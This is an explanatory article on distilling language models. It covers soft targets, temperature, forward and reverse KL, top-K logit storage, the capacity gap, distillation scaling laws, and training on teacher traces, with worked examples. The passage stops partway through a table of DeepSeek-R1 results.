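# Distillation of language models: how students learn from teachers, and what they keep, lose and inherit

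## What distillation is and what a teacher can pass on

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. With language models, those outputs can be text the teacher wrote or the probabilities it gives to each possible next piece of text. The student is often smaller and cheaper to run than the teacher, but developers also distil between models of equal size and from a model into a copy of itself.

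Lambert's *Lecture 7*, part of a course on the later stages of language-model training, defines distillation strictly as matching the teacher's full output distribution and loosely as training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. People who accuse one company of distilling another's chatbot mean the loose sense, since an outsider can usually collect the chatbot's text but not its probabilities.

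### Tokens, probabilities and training signals

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the total. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. To generate text, the model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

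Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine the logits, to reduce the model's error, which is usually measured by cross-entropy. When the training text supplies one correct next token, cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it grows as that probability falls. When a teacher supplies a whole distribution, cross-entropy is the average of this quantity over all possible tokens, weighted by the teacher's probabilities.

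A distribution carries more than a label does. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, take an image with the label "cat". A teacher might give cat 0.72, fox 0.20, dog 0.06 and rabbit 0.02, which adds the information that this cat looks more like a fox than a dog. Suppose that one student reproduces the four numbers exactly and a second student swaps the values for fox and dog. Measured against the label, the two students have the same error, because both give cat 0.72. Telling them apart takes a comparison of whole distributions, and the standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

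$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Here $q_k$ is the teacher's probability for option $k$ and $p_k$ is the student's. Using natural logarithms, the first student's divergence is zero and the second's is about 0.17. As Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, cross-entropy against the teacher equals this divergence plus a term that depends only on the teacher. Minimising one therefore also minimises the other. Exchanging $q$ and $p$ generally changes the divergence, and the choice of direction affects what kind of student training produces.

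Supervised fine-tuning continues training an existing model on example answers, token by token, with cross-entropy as the error. The examples can come from people or from a teacher. A trace is text that a teacher wrote, including any reasoning or tool calls before the answer. Fine-tuning on traces is distillation in the loose sense, but it is close to the strict sense because the traces are samples from the teacher's distribution. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from an AI company, notes that such samples give an unbiased estimate of that distribution. A single trace gives a noisy estimate, but over enough samples the frequency of each token approaches the probability that the teacher gave it.

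Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model generates a complete response to a prompt, called a rollout, and a grader gives it a reward. In the simplest arrangement, the whole answer gets one reward, such as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, and the update makes every token in the rollout more or less likely accordingly. This reward provides very little information. In the post's example, a student answers "21" to an arithmetic question, and the reward shows that the answer is wrong but not whether the student did the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic mistake. Thinking Machines compare this to learning chess without a coach, where players learn the result of each game but not which move lost it. Imitating a teacher's traces is more like watching a grandmaster, because every move is instructive but a novice seldom reaches the same positions.

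A scaffold is anything outside a model's weights that helps it when it answers, such as a detailed prompt, a hint, a search over many candidate answers, or repeated calls to the model. A model with a scaffold often does better than the same model without one, so it can serve as a teacher for the unaided model.

Pruning and quantisation are easily confused with distillation because they also reduce the computing resources needed to run a model. Pruning sets some of a trained model's weights to zero. Quantisation stores the weights less precisely, for instance as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Both produce a smaller version of an existing model, whereas distillation trains a student to match the teacher's outputs. The student can therefore have a different size and design from the teacher, and it may not reach its answers in the same way. Distillation was called "model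 compression" in older papers, which blurs the distinction.

### Where the method came from

Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil introduced model compression in 2006. Their teacher was an ensemble, a large set of models that combine their predictions by voting or averaging. Ensembles tend to be accurate but take a lot of computation to run. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana later described the procedure as passing unlabelled data through the ensemble, recording its scores, and training a small network on those scores instead of on human labels. The small networks had a thousandth as many parameters (weights) as the ensembles and were often just as accurate.

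Ba and Caruana then ran a test on speech sounds. A network with one hidden layer and about 12 million parameters misidentified 23.1% of the sounds after training on the original labels. A network of similar size and shape, trained on the scores of a nine-network ensemble, misidentified 21.6%. A network of this size could evidently represent the better solution, but training on labels had not found it. They also noted that a student that mimicked its teacher perfectly would copy the teacher's mistakes along with its correct predictions.

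The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean proposed viewing a model's knowledge as its mapping from inputs to outputs, which another model can learn without sharing any weights. Much of that knowledge is in the probabilities the model gives to wrong answers. A good image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more probable than mistaking it for a carrot. Hinton and his colleagues trained students on the teacher's output probabilities, or "soft targets", after flattening the distributions with a setting called temperature so that the small probabilities counted for more.

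The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained on labels alone made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's soft targets, its errors fell to 74. In speech recognition, a single distilled model kept more than 80% of the accuracy gain from averaging ten models.

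In a further MNIST experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student then made 206 errors on the test set, including 133 on its 1,010 threes, so it recognised most examples of a digit it had never seen. Most of the remaining errors occurred because the student's built-in bias towards answering "3" was far too low. After the researchers raised it, the student got 98.6% of the threes right. They chose the correction by looking at test results, which inflates that figure, but the student recognised most threes even without the correction. Its knowledge of threes must have come from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. A teacher can therefore pass on more than the training examples appear to contain.

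### Three uses in 2026

Hugging Face's review *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) groups recent models' uses of distillation into three kinds. The oldest, which is still common, is training a small student with a large, expensive teacher. Google's Gemma 3 models learned partly from a larger teacher's probabilities or text, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek fine-tuned several small models on reasoning traces from its R1 model.

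The second use is to merge several specialists into one model. Reinforcement learning in one domain tends to erode skills gained in an earlier one, so developers train a separate specialist for each domain and then distil them all into a single student. DeepSeek did this with experts in mathematics, coding and other areas, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The teachers are usually no larger than the student. They are versions of the same base model, each with extra training in one domain. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), for example, describes five specialists trained from one model that handles both images and text. Each was the best of the five in its own domain and behind the others elsewhere. A common origin also makes distillation easier, because comparing two models' probabilities token by token is straightforward only when they share a vocabulary. Song and Zheng warn, however,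 that good specialists do not automatically yield a student with all their strengths.

In the third use, a model learns from another version of itself. Lambert points out that developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to learn from, so they give a copy of the model privileged information (a hint, a worked solution or feedback) that the student will not have in use. That copy then supplies the student's training signal. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trained its Composer 2.5 model partly in this way, inserting hints where the model had gone wrong. An earlier checkpoint (a version of the model saved before some stage of training) can also serve as the teacher, to restore a skill that later training damaged.

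### Score, fidelity and retention

A distillation can be judged in three ways. The first is whether the student scores as well as the teacher on some test. The second is fidelity, or whether the student behaves like the teacher, giving the same answers with similar probabilities and making the same mistakes. The third is whether the student still performs once the scaffold is gone. The share of a gain that remains without the scaffold is called retention, and the term also covers earlier skills that the student still has after training.

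An invented example shows how much these can differ. A model answers 50 of 100 tax questions correctly on its own, and 80 with a tax handbook in its prompt. The model with the handbook is the teacher. The students are two copies of the original model, which are trained by different methods and then answer the same 100 questions with and without the handbook.

| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
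|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with the handbook | 80 | 80 | 74 |
| Same answer as the teacher, both with the handbook | – | 60 | 90 |
| Correct without the handbook | 50 | 56 | 71 |

Student A matches the teacher's score exactly, but its 20 mistakes are on questions the teacher got right, so the two disagree on 40 questions. Without the handbook, A keeps only 6 of the 30 points the handbook had added, a retention of 20%. Student B scores lower with the handbook but keeps 21 of the 30 points, or 70%. It also repeats 16 of the teacher's 20 mistakes. A firm that will always supply the handbook might prefer A, and one that wants to avoid paying for a long prompt on every query should take B. High fidelity includes copying the teacher's faults, so anyone worried about those has reason to check B more closely.

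Fidelity is harder to measure than the table suggests, because two accurate models will often agree even if neither learned from the other. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, illustrate this with three independently trained models whose accuracies are 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of cases, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%, simply because the second is more accurate than the first. To control for this, they train another student in the same way from an unrelated teacher. If that student agrees with the original teacher just as often, the agreement reflects general competence.

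Stanton and colleagues also found that real students can fall well short of copying their teachers. They distilled an image classifier into a network of identical design, so the student did not lack the capacity to match it. Adding more training images brought the student closer to its teacher, but agreement stayed far below 99%, and the student's accuracy on new images fell. With little extra data, the student had been more accurate than the teacher, which a faithful copy cannot be. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, fidelity and accuracy rose together. Closer imitation therefore helps when the teacher has an advantage to pass on, though even then the more faithful student was not always the more accurate one.

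Language models show a similar split. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 reasoning and instruction-following tasks. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, distillation improved mathematics performance by 10.4% for a 0.5-billion-parameter student and by 0.2% for a 7-billion one. But in the mathematics tasks, a student's score had no statistically significant correlation with how often its answers matched the teacher's. Ramesh and colleagues also report that accurate students often failed to reproduce the teacher's reasoning. That finding is weaker because their measure, BLEU, counts overlapping runs of words, so a student that took the same steps in different words would get a low score.

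## Matching the teacher's probabilities

Logit transfer trains the student to reproduce the teacher's next-token distribution at every position in a text. Both models receive the same text up to that position, and the loss is the student's cross-entropy against the teacher's probabilities. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss and keeps the teacher's weights fixed.

### One position, worked through

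Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, A, B, C and D, and the teacher's logits for them are 4, 2, 1 and 0. Raising *e* to these powers gives 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 65.7, gives the teacher's probabilities, which are about 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. A student that has learned nothing yet gives each token a probability of 0.25.

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each of the student's logits rises. For this loss it is simply the student's probability minus the teacher's:

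$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = p_i - q_i$$

As before, $q$ stands for the teacher's probabilities and $p$ for the student's, and $z_i$ is the student's logit for token $i$. Training moves each logit opposite to its gradient, in proportion to the error. It raises the logits of tokens to which the student gives less probability than the teacher does, and lowers the logits of those to which it gives more. In the example, the gradients are −0.58, 0.14, 0.21 and 0.23, so training raises A's logit and lowers the other three, B's the least.

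Now suppose the student gets only one token sampled from the teacher. The target becomes 1 for that token and 0 for the rest. The sample is A 83% of the time, and the gradients are then −0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. This update pushes A up and the other three down equally, even though the teacher gives B nearly three times the probability of C and seven times that of D. About one time in nine, the sample is B, and the update pushes A down.

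Such errors average out over many samples at the same position, but a long passage seldom recurs word for word, so the student usually gets one sample per context. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, found that training on single responses makes each student's outputs less varied than they should be, while students from separate training runs still differ substantially. Averaging over *k* teacher responses reduces the noise in proportion to 1/*k*.

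### Temperature and the mixed loss

When a teacher is nearly certain of its answer, the small probabilities it gives the other answers hardly affect the cross-entropy loss, even if they are informative. Hinton and colleagues give the example of two handwritten 2s. For one, the teacher might give a 3 a probability of one in a million and a 7 one in a billion, and for the other the reverse. These probabilities show which 2 looks like a 3 and which looks like a 7.

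To remedy this, they divided every logit by a temperature *T* before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 2, the logits 4, 2, 1 and 0 become 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.58, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.08. The order stays the same, but D's probability is now large enough to matter. The student uses the same temperature during training and goes back to 1 afterwards.

With a temperature, the gradient becomes $(p_i - q_i)/T$, where both probabilities are the softened ones. When *T* is large, $e^{z/T}$ is close to $1 + z/T$. If the logits of each model also average zero, the gradient simplifies to

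$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{z_i - v_i}{N T^2}$$

where $v_i$ is the teacher's logit and $N$ is the number of options. At high temperatures, distillation therefore amounts to matching the logits themselves by squared error, which is what Caruana's group had done earlier. The student then has to match even the most negative logits. These may carry useful information, but they may also be mostly noise, because the teacher's own training hardly constrained them.

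The $T^2$ in the denominator matters when the student also learns from the correct answers, as it usually does. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \lambda\,T^2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}$ is the cross-entropy against the true label or the actual next token, at temperature 1, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between this term and the teacher term. Without the factor $T^2$, raising the temperature would also shrink the teacher's influence. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels than on the teacher. A small student cannot match the teacher exactly, and they found that erring towards the correct answer helped.

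Their first digit-recognition experiment used a temperature of 20. With 300 or more units in each of the student's two hidden layers, any temperature above 8 worked about equally well. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked significantly better, which suggests that a very small student learns better when it ignores the most negative logits. In another run, the student trained only on 7s and 8s. It misclassified 47.3% of a test set containing all ten digits. The error rate fell to 13.2% after the researchers reduced the student's bias towards 7 and 8, again by an amount chosen on the test set. For speech recognition, the researchers tried temperatures from 1 to 10 and gave the true labels a relative weight of 0.5.

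For language models, the best temperature seems to be 1, which leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tried temperatures from 0.5 to 10 and got the lowest loss at 1 for every size of student. Temperatures above 3 worsened results, especially for smaller students. Their explanation is that an image has one true label, while a sentence can continue in many valid ways, and the teacher's unchanged probabilities already describe that ambiguity.

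Practice still varies. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), which distils Google's Gemma models, uses a temperature of 2 and an even mixture of the two losses. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) applies the temperature only to the teacher, and describes leaving the student's side unscaled as standard when training on fixed text. In the four-token example, applying a temperature of 2 to both sides gives a perfect student the teacher's logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0. Applying it only to the teacher gives the student logits of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, so in use it chooses A 58% of the time instead of 83%.

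### Forward and reverse KL

The divergence that this loss minimises, with the teacher's distribution first, is called forward KL. Reverse KL swaps the two distributions:

$$\text{forward: } \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice between them matters mainly when it cannot. Forward KL weights each option by the teacher's probability, $q_k$. If the teacher often picks an option and the student almost never does, $q_k$ is sizeable and the logarithm is huge, so the term is large. If the teacher almost never picks it, the term is close to zero whatever probability the student gives it. The student can therefore reduce the loss by covering everything the teacher might produce, even if it also gives probability to outputs the teacher would not produce.

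Reverse KL weights each option by the student's probability. An option that the student gives almost no probability therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, even if the teacher rates it as highly likely. The penalty is large when the student gives high probability to an option that the teacher almost never produces. The student minimizes the loss by concentrating on options where the teacher's probability is high, which can mean dropping some of the teacher's alternatives.

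Suppose a teacher predicts how many stars a reviewer will give a divisive film, and puts most of its probability on one star and five stars. The student can only represent distributions with a single peak, so training could produce either of the two distributions below.

| | 1 star | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 stars | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.45 | – | – |
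| Broad student | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Narrow student | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.45 | 0.60 |

Forward KL favours the broad student, even though that student's most likely prediction is three stars, the rating the teacher gives the lowest probability. Reverse KL favours the narrow student, which makes plausible predictions but gives five stars very little probability. Each time the narrow student's probability for five stars halves, its forward KL rises by about 0.31, without limit. Its reverse KL stays bounded however small that probability becomes. If a teacher had two equal, separate peaks and a student copied one perfectly, the student would give each option in that peak twice the teacher's probability, so its reverse KL would be log 2, or about 0.69.

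A real language model can give high probability to two different tokens at any single position. But a small model cannot match the teacher at millions of positions at once, and the divergence affects which errors add least to the loss.

Experiments disagree about whether forward or reverse KL is better, partly because they measure different things. Busbridge and colleagues distilled a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher into a 546-million-parameter student. The student's cross-entropy on held-out text was 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. This test favors forward KL because cross-entropy on real text measures coverage, rising sharply when a model gives almost no probability to a continuation that occurs in the text.

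Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026), in *Distilling What Matters*, instead scored written answers by their overlap with a reference answer, so a student needed only one good answer to score well. They trained partly on the students' own text, a setting in which developers often choose reverse KL. Reverse KL scored higher in four of five teacher–student pairs, by as much as 26.4 to 22.3, and lower in the fifth, by 15.1 to 16.1. They also tried a method that uses forward KL where the teacher is more confident than the student and reverse KL elsewhere, and it never scored more than 0.2 points below the best alternative.

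### Storing only the top K probabilities

Running a large teacher alongside every student takes a lot of compute. Developers can instead run the teacher once over the training text, store its probabilities and reuse them for several students. These take up a lot of storage because the teacher gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each position in the text. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) estimate that storing them for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes with the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.

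The usual way to save space is to keep only the K most probable tokens at each position. For the open model Qwen3-8B, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, calculate that the full set of logits takes 303,872 bytes per position and the top 256 take 1,536. They found values of K from 10 to 128 in other studies. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) points out that the student can also skip computing its other logits if the loss involves only the kept tokens.

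The kept probabilities add up to less than 1, and the trouble comes from how the loss handles the rest. With K = 2, the four-token example keeps 0.83 for A and 0.11 for B, a total of 0.94. One option is to treat the missing probabilities as zero and compare the result with the student's full distribution. Anshumann and colleagues show that the gradient then becomes

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = S\,p_i - q_i$$

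where $S$ is the kept total and $q_i$ is zero for every token left out. For A and B, the gradient vanishes when $p_i = q_i/S$, so the student learns 0.88 and 0.12. For C and D it is always positive, which pushes their probabilities towards zero. The student becomes overconfident about the likeliest tokens and underconfident about all the rest.

Training a student on only the teacher's most probable tokens can be worse than training it without a teacher. Anshumann and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter students with a 3-billion-parameter teacher. The loss was 2.81 without a teacher and 2.75 with the teacher's full distribution. It was 2.87 with only the top 12 tokens and 2.80 with the top 50. It took about 300 tokens to get near the full distribution's loss.

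Another option is to rescale the probabilities so that each model's probabilities add up to 1 over the kept tokens. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that the resulting loss is unaffected by how much total probability the student puts on the other tokens, because it depends only on the ratios among the kept tokens' probabilities. Those ratios stay the same if the student lowers all of its kept logits by the same amount. In their example, with 12 tokens and K = 4, a student matches its teacher perfectly and has 20% of its probability outside the kept set. Lowering its kept logits by log 6 raises that share to 60%. The truncated loss stays at zero, but the full KL divergence rises from zero to 0.335.

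They also saw this drift in training. With K = 256 and no loss on the actual next token, a student based on Llama 3.2 1B ended with 7.8% of its probability outside the kept set, compared with 2.2% for the teacher. A student trained on the full distribution ended at 4.7%. Adding the loss on the actual next token cut the gap to about a quarter.

One remedy, used in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), is to keep the top 20 probabilities and group all other tokens into one category. In the four-token example with K = 2, the student would learn that C and D have a combined probability of about 0.06, but not how to divide it between them. Anshumann and colleagues tested the same idea with 50 tokens and reduced the loss from 2.80 to 2.77. They did better by sampling tokens at random from the teacher's distribution and storing how often each one came up. Unlikely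 tokens then appear occasionally, and the stored frequencies match the teacher's probabilities on average. With about 12 distinct tokens per position, this method matched the loss of 2.75 from training on the full distribution.

Khanbayov and Kurban recommend storing the teacher's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which its last layer computes the logits. For Qwen3-8B this takes 8,192 bytes per position, which is more than storing the top 256 tokens but far less than storing all the logits. Anyone who has the teacher's last layer can rebuild every logit from the stored state. They report that DeepSeek already does this.

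Researchers still disagree about how much truncation matters in practice. Busbridge and colleagues found that keeping 128 tokens raised the student's loss by 0.11, but giving the actual next token a weight of 0.3 brought the loss back to within 0.01 of its value without truncation. Khanbayov and Kurban concede that truncation mattered less in their runs than the choice of teacher and student. But averages can hide rare failures. Khanbayov and Kurban cite a 2026 study of tool use in which truncation removed tokens that decisions depended on, even though the kept tokens held 99.99% of the probability.

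### Different tokenisers and closed models

Besides sharing a vocabulary, teacher and student must divide text at the same places. Even models from the same family can differ slightly. *Inherited or Learned?* reports that the teacher, Google's Gemma 3 4B, has 64 more outputs than the 1B student. Of these, 63 correspond to no token and one is a placeholder for images. The fix was to drop the 64 extra outputs and rescale the teacher's remaining probabilities.

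Matching probabilities is harder when the teacher and student come from different developers, because their tokenisers may divide text differently. One might divide "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful", and the other into "unhelp" and "ful". After the first token, the two models are at different points in the word, so their next predictions are for different pieces of text. The simplest solution is to train the student on text the teacher has generated, which the student's tokeniser can divide in its own way.

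Many closed commercial models reveal no logits, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes, so full logit transfer is mostly limited to developers who own the teacher or can download its weights.

### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

A stronger teacher improves the student up to a point, beyond which it can produce a worse one, an effect known as the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that the KL divergence between student and teacher grew steadily as the teacher improved, which suggests that better teachers are harder to imitate. Eventually the student loses more from poor imitation than it gains from a better teacher. They argue that the gap is in how well each model can learn, which depends on training as well as size.

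*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) confirms the effect with 24 teachers of four sizes, each trained on 10 billion to 300 billion tokens. The student in the main experiment had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. The table gives its average relative improvement on 15 benchmarks over the same model trained without a teacher, for three of the six amounts of teacher training.

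| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8.0B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| 100 billion | 0.7% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 300 billion | 1.5% | 4.3% | 3.5% | 2.8% |

The largest teacher helped most when it had trained on 30 billion tokens, and helped less as it got better. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one the same size as the student helped most. Even the 0.7-billion-parameter teacher helped, though it was smaller than the student and, in the top row, had seen less text. The differences are small, and each figure is the best result from six mixing weights, which makes modest gains look larger. Lu and Liu say that using a single weight for all their measures led to the same findings.

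The gap also appears when the teacher scores the student's own answers. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, trained Qwen2.5 models this way on mathematics problems, with one run per pair. A student with 0.5 billion parameters peaked at 40.8% correct with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, 39.0% with a 7-billion one and 37.7% with a 14-billion one. Larger students kept benefiting from larger teachers, with the 14-billion-parameter student rising from 77.7% to 87.3%. When two teachers had equal scores, students did better with the smaller one.

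### Predicting when distillation pays

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Busbridge and colleagues fitted one for distillation, using students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities.

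The researchers varied the two sides separately. They distilled six fixed teachers into students with many combinations of size and training data, and then distilled teachers with many such combinations into four fixed students. A third set of runs paired a wide range of both. In outline, the law is

$$L_S = L_T + g \times \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

The student's loss $L_S$ equals the teacher's loss $L_T$ plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. The expression in brackets shrinks as the student's size $N$ and its number of training tokens $D$ grow. The other letters are fitted constants, except for $g$, which depends on the teacher's loss and on the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training. When the teacher is weak relative to the student, $g$ is small and the student nearly matches the teacher. As the teacher improves, $L_T$ falls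 but $g$ rises, and past some point $g$ rises fast enough to make the student worse, which is the capacity gap.

The formula fits well, with errors of about 1% or less, even for models stronger than those used to fit it. However, its penalty is always positive, so it can never predict a student that beats its teacher, although some students in the experiments did.

Busbridge and colleagues use this law to derive two conditions that must both hold for distillation to be more efficient than ordinary training. First, the student's training budget must be below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Given enough data, ordinary training always catches up, because an imperfect teacher limits its student. Second, the teacher must already exist or have other uses, such as serving customers or teaching several students. If a developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, using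 the whole budget to train the student directly gives a better result.

According to Busbridge and colleagues' law, the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. Lu and Liu found the same on held-out text from the training source, which is what the law predicts. On other kinds of text and on benchmarks, however, smaller teachers with a higher loss sometimes produced better students than larger ones with a lower loss, so a developer who chose a teacher by its loss alone could pick the wrong one.

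The two studies also differ on the mixed loss. Busbridge and colleagues found that learning from the teacher alone was about as good as the best mixture. Lu and Liu generally found it worse than a mixture, and their weaker teachers worked best with most of the weight on the actual text. They did not count the compute used to train the teacher as part of the student's budget, so their gains do not conflict with the finding that training a teacher for a single student is a poor use of compute.

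Google has used logit transfer at a much larger scale in its Gemma models. The report on *Gemma 2* (2024) describes training on a teacher's next-token probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues list the Gemma family among those in which distillation beat ordinary pretraining, but they also mention a 2024 study that found the opposite. According to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), Google used distillation again for Gemma 3, in both pretraining and instruction tuning, and trained the 12-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens. That is more than 20 times as many tokens as in the longest run behind the scaling law, so judging whether ordinary training would have caught up by then requires extrapolating from the law.

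## Training on the teacher's written answers

In trace transfer, the teacher writes complete answers to a set of prompts, and the student trains on them with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This requires neither the teacher's probabilities nor a shared tokeniser.

### From word probabilities to whole answers

The usual derivation comes from machine translation. A language model's probability for a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities it gives to each successive word. A teacher therefore has a distribution over complete answers as well as over next words, and Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, proposed training the student to match it:

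$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_{y} q(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a complete answer, and $q$ and $p$ are again the teacher's and student's probabilities. This is the same cross-entropy as in logit transfer, except that the sum now has a term for every possible answer. Kim and Rush used a vocabulary of 50,000 words for English–German translation, which allows about $10^{94}$ possible sentences of 20 words, far too many to sum over directly.

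One way round this is to sample answers from the teacher and average the student's loss over them, which gives the right result on average. Another is to replace the whole distribution with its single most probable answer. Suppose a teacher gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A student that trains on samples sees the first answer about six times in ten and learns to vary its answers roughly as the teacher does. A student that trains on best-scoring answers sees only the first. Either way, the loss on a single answer $\hat{y}$ is

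$$-\log p(\hat{y} \mid x) = -\sum_j \log p(\hat{y}_j \mid x, \hat{y}_{<j})$$

which is exactly the error that fine-tuning would use if a person had written the answer.

Kim and Rush trained students on the teacher's most probable translations, which they found approximately with beam search. This method extends several partial translations at once and keeps those with the highest probability. Training on these translations worked much better than matching the teacher's probabilities word by word, even though a single translation held only about 1.3% of the teacher's probability on average. The table gives BLEU scores, which here measure overlap with a human translation, for a teacher with 221 million parameters and students with 84 million. Perplexity is lower when a model gives real text a higher probability.

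| English–German model | BLEU, taking the likeliest word each time | BLEU, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 17.7 | 19.5 | 6.7 |
| Student without a teacher | 14.7 | 17.6 | 8.2 |
| Student with the teacher's word probabilities | 15.4 | 17.7 | 8.0 |
| Student with the teacher's translations | 18.9 | 19.0 | 22.7 |

The student that learned from translations was the best translator of the three students and by far the worst at predicting real text. It put 16.9% of its probability on its own top translation, compared with 0.9% for the student without a teacher. Kim and Rush suggest that a small student does better when it uses its capacity to model only the region around the teacher's best answer. A user needs only one good translation, so losing variety did little harm here. The advantage was less clear on a smaller Thai–English dataset, where, with beam search, the student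 trained on translations scored 13.4 and the one trained on word probabilities scored 13.6.

### Building the training set

For reasoning tasks, developers usually sample several answers to each prompt instead of searching for the most probable one. They start with prompts, preferably problems whose answers a program can check. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with a known solution, and for code it runs a set of tests. Otherwise, another model can grade the answers. Developers then discard answers that fail, are unreadable or are repetitive, and fine-tune the student on the rest. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek did this while building R1. DeepSeek generated candidate answers with an intermediate model, kept the best, and mixed them with material that did not involve reasoning, for a total of about 800,000 samples.

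Keeping only correct answers is called rejection sampling. The student then learns from the teacher's distribution conditional on the answer being right, so it could in principle make fewer mistakes than the teacher. The filter also over-represents easy problems. If the teacher gets a problem right with probability $a$ and writes $k$ answers, at least one correct answer survives with probability $1-(1-a)^k$. With four attempts, a problem that the teacher solves 80% of the time almost always stays in the training set, while one that it solves 5% of the time stays in only about 19% of the time. Developers can compensate by sampling more answers to hard problems, though this takes more compute.

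A check on the final answer also lets through bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer, and it cannot detect traits of the teacher that are unrelated to correctness. It doesn't fix a weakness of the fine-tuning step either. The student trains only on the teacher's text and never on its own, so early errors can compound when it generates text itself.

### From imitated style to distilled reasoning

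Early attempts to copy commercial chatbots in this way were disappointing. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated the students' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks, the students closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. They had picked up ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy, and the raters often missed the difference. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models would gain more from better base models than from imitation.

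The results of DeepSeek's R1 students suggest that conclusion was too pessimistic. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning six open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on 800,000 samples generated with R1. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on the students, although it expected that adding some would improve them further. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt. AIME is an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, MATH-500 is a set of easier competition problems, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

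| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
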